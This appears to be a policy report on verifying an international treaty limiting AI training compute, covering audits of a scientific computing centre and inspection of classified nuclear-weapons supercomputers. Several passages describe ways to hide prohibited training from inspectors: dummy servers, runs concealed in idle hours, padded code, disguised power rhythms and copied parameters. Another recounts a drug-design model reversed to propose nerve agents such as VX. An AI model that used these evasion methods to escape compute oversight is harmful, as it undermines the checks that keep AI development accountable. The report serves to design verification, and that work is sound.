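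A narrow model can still be dangerous within its field. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported an experiment with a drug-design model that normally avoided toxic molecules. When they reversed that preference, the model proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The experiment needed so little computing that no practical limit on FLOP would have caught it. It therefore strongly supports separate rules on toxic chemistry and dangerous biology for models of any size, but gives little reason for strict compute limits on weather models.

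Some methods developed for science can also help train general models. One of ORBIT-2's methods divides a map into tiles and processes each on a separate GPU, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the map instead of its square. This works because the weather at one point depends mostly on conditions nearby. The method would probably work badly for language models, because a word may depend on something many pages earlier. Another method, Hybrid-OP, splits the model's matrices among GPUs to reduce communication between them. Language models use the same kind of matrices and could benefit from it more easily.

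The draft's list of approved techniques would partly restrict such methods, since Scher and colleagues include ways of dividing work among chips in their definition of frontier methods. But a team could still develop a method in smaller runs and publish it. So far, techniques have mostly moved from general AI research to scientific models. ORBIT-2, for example, relies heavily on techniques from general AI research, including the transformer design.

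Narrow models could reasonably have higher compute limits and faster approval, but they should still require declarations and records, because inspectors need these to confirm that a model is narrow. New training methods need their own review, whether they come from a climate institute or an AI company.

### Six questions for a reviewer

A reviewer could classify a mixed project with the following questions, using the thresholds in the MIRI draft and the model clause.

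1. **Does any part of the project change a neural network's weights?** If not, as with 4D-Var or the use of a finished model, the limits on training do not apply. Inspectors only need to check that the answer is true.
2. **Could the project exceed 10^22 FLOP if every chip trained at peak speed?** The reviewer includes earlier work on the same model and time at other centres. If the total stays below the threshold, the project needs no approval.
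3. **Which model does the training start from?** If it is a language model or another general-purpose model, the limits on post-training apply, even if all the new data is scientific.
4. **Can the group show which computing was training?** If so, the reviewer counts only that part, including trials and failed attempts. Otherwise the whole job counts. A total below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval.
5. **Does the model learn from and produce only scientific data?** If so, and if it started untrained or from a model that met the same conditions, it can have the higher limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model that reads or writes ordinary language comes under the general limits.
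6. **Could the model or the training method be dangerous for another reason?** The reviewer asks this about every project, including those that need no approval. Specialists should examine models that could help design pathogens or poisons, and methods that could make general-purpose models much cheaper to train.

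## Auditing a year of jobs

Inspectors responsible for a whole computing centre cannot study every job, so they should start with quick checks that leave less work for the slower ones. The fictional centre in this example has the hardware of Jean Zay's newest partition, whose 1,456 H100s provide 12.75 million GPU-hours a year. Léobet and colleagues put the hours actually used at about 11.39 million. Suppose 1,000 projects share those hours. This is plausible, since GENCI's *Rapport d’activités* counts 2,489 requests for computer time and over 6,000 active users at France's three national centres in 2025.

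The auditors work for the agreement's inspectorate. They want to know whether anyone trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold at which the MIRI draft's ban begins.

### Ruling out projects by arithmetic

Performing 10^24 operations takes about 281,000 GPU-hours at the H100's 16-bit peak and about 140,000 at its 8-bit peak. The auditors should use the lower figure because the MIRI draft counts 8-bit operations in full. Dividing 12.75 million GPU-hours by the unrounded lower figure gives just under 91, so at most 90 projects could each have crossed the threshold in a year.

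The real number would be much smaller, because few projects get that much time. GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science* mentions two that did. The company LightOn used 800,000 H100-hours to train a language system for offices, and a university group studying ion channels, the electrical gates in nerve cells, used more than 400,000. If 15 projects at the fictional centre exceeded the floor and used 5 million hours in total, none of the other 985 could have crossed the threshold alone.

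GENCI's small grants of up to 50,000 GPU-hours are measured in converted hours, so auditors have to check which hours they are counting. According to IDCS's *GENCI national clusters*, one hour on an A100 counts as two. Even if all 50,000 were H100-hours, they could yield only about a third of 10^24 FLOP. But the grants are renewable, and a training run can continue past 31 December, so auditors should add up each project's hours over several years.

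This check adapts an idea from Scher and Thiergart (2024). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes locating the chips, excluding facilities that cannot support a large training run, and then verifying what the remaining facilities do. It excludes hardware by the number and type of chips, which would not rule out the fictional centre, since that centre could reach 10^24 FLOP in 20 days at 40 percent efficiency. Excluding projects saves more work but gives weaker assurance, because a machine with too few chips physically cannot do a large run, while a project with a small account is limited only by a rule. At the Bulgarian centre Discoverer, the scheduler blocks further GPU jobs once a project has used up its hours, according to Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing*, but the centre can extend the allocation. The auditors should therefore count the hours each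 project used rather than the hours it was allocated.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest dividing a machine into pods of, say, 128 chips, with links between pods too slow for training. This could stop a run that needs thousands of chips. But a single pod of 128 H100s at 40 percent efficiency reaches 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months, so the method suits a much higher limit than the MIRI draft's.

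The 985 small projects used 6.1 million hours in total, enough for eight training runs of 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent efficiency. Before ruling these projects out, the auditors have to check whether any of them worked on the same model. They can compare members, program files and shared storage folders, and ask other centres for the same records. This check might miss a group that used unrelated names and moved its model between projects on a memory stick. If the auditors instead grouped all projects from the same university, they would have to reconsider many unrelated ones.

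Arithmetic is far less useful at the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, because the floor is only about 1,400 hours and the average project at this centre uses eight times as much.

### Making the hours and the electricity add up

The auditors next check that the recorded hours add up to the machine's full capacity. The table shows what the accounts might look like if a busy GPU, with its share of the node, draws 0.7 kilowatts and an idle one draws 0.15. The two totals and the 11.39 million hours in use match Jean Zay's figures, but the breakdown is invented.

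| Use | GPU-hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Projects' jobs | 11.10 million | 7,770 MWh |
| Staff tests | 0.29 million | 203 MWh |
| Idle | 0.86 million | 129 MWh |
| Switched off for repairs | 0.50 million | 0 |
| Storage | None | 410 MWh |
| Total | 12.75 million | 8,512 MWh |

Idle hours need checking as closely as busy ones because a large training run could be hidden in them. A run of 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent efficiency takes about 700,000 GPU-hours, which would fit into the time this centre recorded as idle. It would add about 385 MWh, or 4.5 percent, to the electricity use. The run could not be detected from the annual bill, because the total would still match the log if busy GPUs drew an average of 0.67 kilowatts instead of 0.7. A separate meter on each rack would work much better, since a rack logged as idle should draw about a fifth of its normal power.

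Someone also has to confirm that the chips exist and work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men staged dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. At the fictional centre, dummies could pass as idle or broken nodes while the real chips trained a model elsewhere. Auditors can guard against this by picking some of these nodes and running a test program on them.

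Honest records are often inconsistent too. GENCI reports that companies used 70 percent of the hours on Jean Zay's newest partition, or about 630,000 hours a year. But LightOn alone used 800,000 hours, and 70 percent of the partition's effective capacity would be about 8 million hours. The figures may use different units or cover different periods, but an auditor would need the job records to resolve the mismatch.

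Those records can have gaps. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), a study of electricity use in a large group of GPU clusters, could match only 47 percent of 77.8 million job executions to a second set of records on scheduling delays. The matched executions covered 59 percent of the GPU-hours. The match rate rose sharply around day 108, and in a restricted part of the data nearly every GPU-hour had a match. An auditor who found such a jump would want to know what changed then, and would trust the earlier months less.

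For projects that declare training, the auditors can also ask whether the model explains the hours. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this compute accounting. One of their methods assumes that the developer used the chips efficiently:

hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × efficiency)

For the French language model Lucie, the rule would explain only 68,000 of the project's 574,564 hours at 40 percent efficiency, leaving seven-eighths unexplained, although nothing suggests that the team hid anything. Baker and colleagues recognise the danger of false alarms and propose that inspectors help inefficient users speed up their programs. Accepting logs of crashes, restarts and test runs would be more practical at a university centre.

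Training programs often repeat some calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a model that needs 10^25 operations may take 1.5 × 10^25 as a result. A developer could also falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the time to train another model. To detect this, the auditors would have to check the program's settings and time a short piece of it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a further check on completeness. A device would hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving the building, and the operator would later have to show that the declared work accounts for this traffic. The check could reveal an undeclared model file sent to another centre, but it would be harder to apply where thousands of users move their own data in and out every day.

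### Three hundred false alarms

Suppose that after these steps, 10,000 large jobs remain whose owners declared that they involved no training. The auditors run a classifier on the power and activity readings. It detects 95 percent of training jobs and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others, close to the error rates in published tests. Five of the 10,000 jobs belong to prohibited training runs.

The classifier flags 4.75 of the five on average. It also flags 3 percent of the other 9,995, or about 300:

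4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 299.85) = 0.016

Only about one flag in 64 is real. The classifier is still useful because it reduces 10,000 jobs to 305, but a flag is too weak to justify an accusation. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave 4.5 real flags and nine false ones, so one in three would be real. The errors might not be independent, because a chemistry code that uses FP64 emulation could resemble training in both the power readings and the chip's own counters.

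Sorting the flags by project and program makes them easier to audit. On 256 GPUs, with a limit of 48 hours per job, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 58 jobs, and the classifier would probably flag about 55 of them. It would also repeatedly flag a simulation that resembles training, so the 300 false alarms might come from only a dozen programs. Once an auditor has examined one of these programs, they can clear its other jobs with the same explanation, as long as the file hashes match.

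When Kimpson tested his check on declared work, it wrongly flagged 5 of 850 short recordings. Each was the first of its run, so an auditor could treat flags from the start of a job as less serious. Such checks may also miss some hidden training. In the same experiments, when hidden training ran on a chip alongside the declared work, some of the scores overlapped with those of declared work alone.

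Training is harder to hide from a detector that observes for longer. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to disguise the rhythm of training in a building's power use, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. In its strongest form, this method hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small training tests, the method required roughly two to four times the usual computation to produce an equally good model. Like their main result, these figures come from simulated data and may not carry over to a building running many climate codes.

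### Random slices of machine time

A classifier can miss a well-disguised run altogether, so the auditors also examine some of the machine's time at random, whether or not anything looks suspicious. Each slice is one hour on one GPU. If a hidden run uses a share *p* of the machine's time, the chance that *n* slices include at least one from that run is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a run that uses 5 percent of the machine, 59 slices give a 95 percent chance. At 40 percent efficiency, such a run would reach 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the Strict Threshold. Smaller runs need many more slices.

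| Share of the machine | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40 percent efficiency | Slices for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,275,000 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 29 |
| 5 percent | 638,000 | 9.1 × 10^23 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 128,000 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 299 |
| 0.055 percent | 7,000 | 10^22 | About 5,400 |

The auditors must sample slices of machine time rather than jobs. If they picked 59 of the 10,000 jobs at random, they would have only a 3 percent chance of including one of the five violations. Sampling by time makes them more likely to pick a very large job, because it takes up thousands of hours but appears only once in a list of jobs. The hours they sample from must also include idle time, repairs and staff tests.

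Auditors could sample part of a hidden run and fail to recognise it. If they recognised disguised training four times out of five, they would need 74 slices instead of 59. They also have to choose the slices themselves, after the centre has handed over hashes of its records. Otherwise the operator could run an innocent program in the chosen hours or invent one afterwards.

### Running part of the work again

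For each slice, the auditors need to check that the declared program ran. Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the inspectorate demand a declaration of what the chips did, then rerun declared work at its own facility to check the declaration. The facility would need the same type of chip, as well as strict security because the centre would be handing over code and data.

To check a long-running program, an auditor can take two consecutive saved states, restart the program from the earlier one and see whether it reaches the later one. Baker and colleagues point out that this works for physics simulations as well as for training. If a program processes many separate items, the auditor can rerun a random selection. In the invented battery project, each new structure took about six minutes on one node, so rerunning 100 of them would take about ten node-hours.

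The results will rarely match to the last digit. Computers round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thousands of parallel calculations on a GPU may finish in a slightly different order each time. In a weather simulation, tiny differences grow until the two runs show different storms. Training has the same problem, and it also uses random numbers to set the starting parameters and shuffle the data.

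Auditors can reduce the differences by using the same chips, software and random seeds, and by comparing short stretches of a job. They can then repeat a stretch several times to see how much the results vary without cheating. If the saved state lies well outside that range, something is wrong. For a long weather simulation, comparing averages, such as rainfall over a region, makes more sense than comparing the position of each storm. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but nobody appears to have tested this across the range of codes at a scientific centre.

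A matching result doesn't prove that the program used all the declared hours. A group could run a simulation in 200,000 hours, declare 600,000 and use the other 400,000 to train a model, so the auditors also have to time the rerun. The group could then submit a deliberately slow version of its code, padded with calculations that don't affect the result. Baker and colleagues consider such padding one of the harder tricks to counter.

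Training code can also be written to copy finished parameters from a file disguised as data, so that the run appears to reach the right result. Inspectors who can read the code have a good chance of spotting this, and open science projects have little reason to refuse them access. Checking only the finished model would be a weaker test. *OVIG* (2026) notes that someone can skip part of the work and still produce a model that behaves as expected, while mathematical proofs of the whole computation remain impractical for routine large training runs.

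Saved states take up a lot of space, and most groups delete them when a project ends, so an audit of a year's jobs can't wait until the year is over. The centre could send the auditors a hash of each state as the program writes it and keep the files for a month. The auditors would draw about five slices each month.

### Staff and computer time

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what such an audit would cost. The estimate below is based on assumptions about how long each task takes.

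| Task | Assumption | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding and linking projects | Mostly automatic | 40 |
| Reconciling hours, meters and chips | Five days a month | 60 |
| Examining flags | 305 at half a day each | 153 |
| Examining slices | 59 at one day each | 59 |
| Preparing and comparing reruns | 59 at two days each | 118 |
| Total | | 430 |

At 220 working days a year, this work would take two people. Four would be more realistic, since inspectors should work in pairs and someone has to conduct interviews. At $200,000 each, including travel, a team of four would cost $800,000 a year.

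The computing is cheaper. If the auditors rerun each job three times, for an hour each time on 100 GPUs, the total is 17,700 GPU-hours, or about $53,000 at $3 an hour. A facility with 128 H100s could do this in six days and could serve dozens of centres. The whole audit would cost about 2.5 percent of the value of the computer time the centre provides. Jobs that need more than 128 GPUs would have to run again on the centre's own machine, with inspectors watching.

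Enforcing the Monitored Threshold with the same method would take far too much staff time. At three days per slice, 5,400 slices would occupy more than 70 people for a year. For runs of that size, the inspectorate would have to rely mainly on declarations, classifiers and the risk that somebody discloses a violation.

### When a result stays unexplained

Suppose an engineering group declared 300,000 hours of airflow simulation, but the rerun suggests the work should have taken 180,000. The extra 120,000 hours may have gone to crashes, slow storage or an older version of the code. The auditors should first ask the group for its error logs and rerun the old version. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with such requests, and point to the standing commissions that arms control treaties use to settle ambiguities. If the answers don't explain the extra hours, the auditors can take more samples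 from that project, then ask to read more of its code and data.

Inspectors can also look for other kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own.

| Layer | What it could add at this centre | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of what each chip ran | Insecure chips may need replacing |
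| Taps on the network | Samples of the data that servers exchange | One tap can fill a terabyte drive in ten seconds |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Most of the audit described here | Needs new sensors and a trusted facility |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from system administrators | Depends on how loyal the accomplices are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | People may lie without detection |
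| National intelligence | Evidence from outside the centre | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start almost immediately. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant staff regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, each for the same length of time, so that the operator cannot tell who reported something. They expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their proposals are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and this centre has fewer chips than that.

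If the 120,000 hours remain unexplained, the auditors should add them to a running total for the centre. Scher and Thiergart test whether enough unverified time is left for a violation. Here, nobody could have performed 10^24 operations in less than about 140,000 hours, or 1.1 percent of the machine's capacity, even at the 8-bit peak. The engineering group alone would account for most of that limit, and a second project like it would push the total over.

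Exceeding the margin doesn't prove a violation, but Article VII requires the chips to be powered off whenever the inspectorate decides its methods cannot provide sufficient assurance. Baker and colleagues treat such a pause as an emergency measure, which seems wiser for a shared machine, since researchers would lose about 35,000 GPU-hours for each day of shutdown. Inspectors could instead suspend the project concerned, seal its files and let the other 999 projects continue while they investigate.

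The margin also shrinks when several centres cooperate. If a government ran ten centres of this size, each could leave only about 14,000 GPU-hours unexplained before the total was enough for a prohibited run. Lucie's developers would have had to account for nearly 98 percent of their GPU-hours to stay within that limit, even if every other project at the centre had accounted for all of its own.

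## Verifying supercomputers used for classified weapons work

An auditor at an open science centre can read source code, rerun jobs and question the researchers. No government would let foreign inspectors do this freely on a supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons. The largest American machine of this kind has four times as many accelerators as Alps, and its operators use AI as well.

### What the weapons laboratories compute

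The United States ended underground nuclear tests in 1992 and in 1995 began a programme to maintain its warheads through experiments and simulation. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, runs the programme with the Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories.

A full weapon simulation covers the conventional explosion that compresses the nuclear material and the chain reaction that follows. Other programs calculate how a warhead would behave in a fire, or how plutonium changes as it ages. Scientists can't check the answers with a new nuclear test, so they repeat a calculation many times with slightly different inputs to find out how uncertain the result is. From outside, such a series could look like a training run, since both could appear as thousands of accelerators working for days on similar jobs.

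Lawrence Livermore uses El Capitan for classified weapons work and for research on fusion, nonproliferation and counterterrorism (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Before the machine moved to classified work, scientists used it to develop a tsunami warning system. Los Alamos has Crossroads, which contains only CPUs, and Venado, which has 2,560 of the GH200 modules found in Alps. Two more machines, Mission and Vision, should be complete in 2027 and 2028. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Mission will replace Crossroads and be used only for classified work.

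### How quickly they could train a model

Glenn Lockwood's reference page *El Capitan* counts 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, each of which combines a CPU and a GPU. AMD rates the chip at about 980 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, almost the same as an H100. At 40 percent efficiency, the machine's speed is:

44,544 × (980 × 10^12) × 0.4 = 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The table applies the same calculation to all three machines. The last column again corresponds to the estimate for Grok 4.

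| Machine | Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,544 MI300As | 10 minutes | 16 hours | 11 months |
| Venado | 2,560 GH200s | 2.7 hours | 11 days | 16 years |
| Crossroads | About 11,800 CPUs | 5.4 hours | 3 weeks | 31 years |

El Capitan could complete a training run on the scale of Grok 4, but the weapons programme would have to give up the whole machine for most of a year. Inspectors therefore could not ignore it, even if an agreement banned only runs on that scale.

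The figures for Crossroads are the least certain. Its public rating is only about 4 × 10^16 operations per second on 64-bit numbers, but its Intel processors have small matrix units that can handle 16-bit numbers 32 times as fast. A training program might fall well short of 40 percent efficiency on such a machine, but inspectors still shouldn't assume that a machine without accelerators is harmless.

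Newer hardware needs much less space for the same computation. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes Starlight, the first part of Mission, as two racks of a design that holds 72 NVIDIA Rubin chips per rack. At the chips' 8-bit rating, two such racks could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, close to Venado's time with 16-bit numbers. The announcement gives no chip totals for the finished Mission and Vision.

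### AI at the weapons laboratories

In 2025 Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network and installed an OpenAI reasoning model on it, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identifies as o3. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share the machine, and NNSA (2025) lists plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats among the subjects they study. An inspector would find signs of AI on Venado every day, even though running o3 involves no training.

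Livermore also uses AI to run simulations. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that set up fusion simulations, run them and build surrogate models from the results. The agents run on El Capitan, according to *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025). A physics project on this machine may therefore include some AI training.

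The weapons agency has its own part in the Genesis Mission. A week after the executive order that created the mission, NNSA (2025) asked companies for information on AI for national security. The request covered classified AI development, preparing training data and developing models, ExecutiveGov reported. The agency's weapons office then paid Amazon Web Services (AWS) $10 million for a pilot in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*.

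In June 2026 NNSA announced the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation for Secret/Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons design (NNSA, 2026). The cloud will host the agency's first Genesis Mission workloads. Brandon Williams, the agency's head, described his role as running "the dark side" of the mission and said the agency had to keep pace with industry (FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*).

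Much of the laboratories' work for Genesis is civilian. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). None of these announcements shows that a weapons laboratory has trained a large general-purpose model.

A foreign government would have good reason to reject a blanket exclusion for weapons computing. It could hardly accept a promise that weapons supercomputers run only physics. The owner also decides what is classified, so if secrecy alone exempted a machine, a government could exempt part of a commercial data centre by moving classified work into it.

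### What an inspection could expose

The programs are secret because they contain what designers learned from decades of test explosions. The input files may be more sensitive, since they describe the shapes and materials of particular weapons. Under American law, information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries build such weapons, which would restrict what inspectors from those countries could see. On Venado, inspectors might also come across the weights of o3, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

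An inspector could learn about the weapons work even from a scheduler log without names. A sudden series of large jobs might mean that engineers had found a fault in a warhead or started on a new design. The number of repeated runs could indicate how uncertain they were about a result.

Telemetry could also reveal classified information. Classifiers can recognise some programs by how they use a machine, so a foreign intelligence service could try to use telemetry to work out when a laboratory changed its method or moved to a finer grid. It is unclear how much a power reading would reveal about a weapon, and a laboratory that knew would be unlikely to publish it.

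Negotiators could choose among five arrangements, or combine them.

| Arrangement | What it could prove | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion below a compute ceiling | The machine is too small for a prohibited run | Number and type of chips |
| Managed access | The hardware matches its declaration | Layout, chips and cabling |
| Outside measurement of power and network traffic | Activity does or doesn't resemble training | When the machine is busy, and the size and rhythm of large jobs |
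| Automated check | Measurements pass or fail an agreed test | A series of yes-or-no answers |
| Hardware unable to train at scale | A prohibited run would take years | Design of the chips and network |

### Exclusion and its nuclear precedent

The IAEA's standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, already has a rule for secret military activities. Paragraph 14 lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine. The government must promise not to use the material in weapons while it is outside inspection. It must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must agree to the arrangement, but it has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it. Australia has been negotiating such an arrangement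 for its planned nuclear-powered submarines.

A similar rule for computing would have governments report the number of chips in a weapons machine and promise not to train prohibited models on it. But the IAEA can measure submarine fuel when it comes back, whereas computing time leaves nothing to measure. The exclusion would therefore be safe only for machines too small to break the limit. To keep a run of 10^24 FLOP from finishing within a year at 40 percent efficiency, the ceiling would have to be:

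10^24 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds) = 80 H100s

El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,000. Even the ceiling of 80 would fail if a government waited two years or combined several excluded clusters.

A small excluded cluster could still be useful, since eighty H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in under four days, enough to fine-tune a large language model on classified documents. A laboratory could do its secret AI training there and declare that it trains no models on its main machine. Inspectors would then have a simpler question to answer about the main machine, but projects that train surrogate models during a simulation would have to move that step elsewhere.

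### Visiting the machine or measuring from outside

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for *managed access*, inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Any party can request a challenge inspection of a site in another party's territory. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to visit only a limited number of buildings, which they choose at random. If the host keeps inspectors away from an object, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object is unrelated to a violation. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules have never been tested in a real dispute at a weapons laboratory.

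At El Capitan, staff could stop all jobs while inspectors counted the chips in cabinets of their choice, traced cables and checked seals. This would confirm what the machine can do. Logging off the computers is a sensible precaution in a chemical inspection, but in an AI inspection it would hide whether the machine was being used to train a frontier model.

The best time for inspectors to visit is before classified work starts. El Capitan and Venado both ran open science first. Inspectors could install sensors during such a period and record what known simulations and training programs look like on the machine. An agreement could require an open period of a few months for every new weapons computer.

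After that, inspectors could stay outside. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the site and X-ray some of them, but not enter the factory. At a computing centre, they would meter the electricity and data crossing the perimeter.

A 16-hour training run would use only about 0.2 percent of the electricity that El Capitan uses in a year at full load, so inspectors would need power readings frequent enough to show the repeating rises and falls typical of training. Those readings would also reveal when the laboratory ran its largest jobs. Inspectors monitoring network traffic could detect a finished model being sent out of the building, but not if staff carried it out on a drive or used it on site.

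Governments have accepted disclosures of this kind before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share with each other nearly all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Two governments might accept a similar exchange of power readings from their weapons computers, but only if both thought they were revealing about the same amount.

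### Devices that answer only yes or no

Warhead inspectors face a similar problem. They want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation that would prove it also reveals the design. Engineers therefore developed the *information barrier*, a device that measures the radiation, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. In 2000 American scientists demonstrated one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos. It checked, among other things, whether an object contained plutonium and whether the amount exceeded a minimum. No treaty has yet used such a device to verify warheads.

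Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it contains a hidden transmitter, while the inspectors worry that it has been secretly programmed to show a green light whatever it measures. One solution is to build several identical copies openly. The inspectors choose one to measure the warhead and take another home to dismantle. The copy that measured the warhead never leaves the site.

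On El Capitan, sealed devices could measure each cabinet's power draw and report once an hour whether it resembled that of a training run. Inspectors could test the devices by running a published training program, which would reveal nothing about weapons. However, the power studies did not cover El Capitan's MI300A processors, which combine a CPU and GPU and would cause the same difficulty as the modules in Alps.

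False alarms would be the main difficulty. If the devices wrongly showed red for 1 percent of cabinet-hours, those hours would be enough for five training runs of 10^24 FLOP each year. A weapons laboratory, unlike an open centre, could not explain a red light by showing the job. The false-alarm rate would have to stay below about 0.18 percent to leave too little unexplained time for even one such run at 40 percent efficiency. The laboratory could offer to repeat a suspicious job in front of a second device that works on a different principle, but a code that set off a false alarm on the first device might also set one off on the second.

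Reruns could settle more of these cases if nobody had to see the code. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They propose special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can process secret data without disclosing it. The approach relies on *confidential computing*, which protects data even while a chip is processing it and can produce a signed record of which program ran.

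The hardware that gathers the evidence could be built into the accelerator or be a separate device beside it. A separate device would suit El Capitan better, because its chips are already installed. The device could record digital fingerprints of the work as it happened. The laboratory would later send encrypted samples of the work to the shared centre, where an agreed program would rerun them and report only whether the results matched the fingerprints.

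Harack and colleagues think that rules on data centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. A weapons laboratory would be especially hard to verify. Its managers would be reluctant to send weapons codes to another country even in encrypted form, since someone who kept a copy might break the encryption years later. A sealed room at Livermore would avoid that risk, but the other country would have to trust a room on American soil.

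A more powerful machine also takes more samples to audit, because the same violation takes up a smaller share of its time. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes up only 0.18 percent of El Capitan's year, so inspectors would need about 1,650 random slices for a 95 percent chance of including part of it. At the fictional centre, they would need 53.

### Hardware that cannot train at scale

A sealed machine that is physically unsuited to training would give the strongest assurance and require the least disclosure, because the laboratory could run whatever it liked on it. But the machine would have to be very slow to rule out a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Limiting El Capitan to 64-bit numbers would not be enough. At its published 64-bit peak of 2.79 × 10^18 operations per second and 40 percent efficiency, it would still finish such a run in about ten days. Slower links between cabinets would hinder training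 more than the 64-bit limit, but they would also hinder large weapon simulations and climate codes.

The laboratories are also buying hardware better suited to AI. Los Alamos expects each Rubin chip in Mission and Vision to have more than 12 times the AI performance of a GPU in Venado. NNSA plans to run both simulations and AI agents on these machines (NNSA, 2026). Negotiators who wanted an agreement to require hardware that cannot be used for AI training would have to persuade the agency to reverse this policy.

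### Unequal inspection under the MIRI draft

Article VII.5 of the MIRI draft would allow "differentiated verification approaches" for different facilities. The agreement's technical body would consider how likely a facility is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits.

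The two criteria conflict at the weapons laboratories, and the draft doesn't rank them. Venado is highly sensitive, which favours lighter inspection, but it also runs a leading company's AI models, which favours closer inspection. Scher and colleagues justify the provision partly with military data centres whose work has "nothing to do with AI", which is no longer true of Venado or El Capitan.

Article VII.5 changes how inspectors check a site but leaves the limits on training in place. The duty to power off chips that inspectors cannot verify would also still apply, even to El Capitan. A nuclear power seems unlikely to agree to shut down the computer it uses to assess its weapons. Officials would more likely come under pressure to call weak evidence sufficient.

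Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different facilities could make the agreement look unfair and less likely to succeed. Switzerland could reasonably ask why Alps should have permanent on-site inspectors when El Capitan, with four times as many accelerators, had only sealed sensors. The draft adds to the problem by making the United States and China the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so both would help decide how to inspect their own military computers.

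Negotiators could reduce the unfairness by requiring the same chance of detecting a violation everywhere and letting only the methods vary. They could also limit how much computing capacity each country may designate as sensitive. If automated devices worked well enough for El Capitan, any other centre should be free to choose them over visiting inspectors.

### China and other nuclear powers

Russia, China, Britain and France have also stopped nuclear test explosions and rely on simulation, so any arrangement for El Capitan would have to work for their machines too. France has entered in the public Top500 ranking a weapons supercomputer that uses GH200 modules and has computing power similar to Venado's. The US government restricted chip sales to several Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015 because it believed their machines supported nuclear weapons work. Chinese centres have since stopped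 submitting their fastest computers to the ranking, and no reliable public figures exist for repeating the El Capitan calculation at a Chinese weapons laboratory.

This difference in openness would affect the negotiations, because a chip count would be a major disclosure for China, while the United States has already published most of what a count would reveal about El Capitan. The two governments could exchange the figures confidentially, as the parties to START I did when they shared the locations of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

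A declaration would not show whether a government had left a machine out. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those equivalent to around 1,000. An undeclared machine the size of Venado, which is equivalent to about 2,560 H100s, might escape notice, and it could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 11 days.
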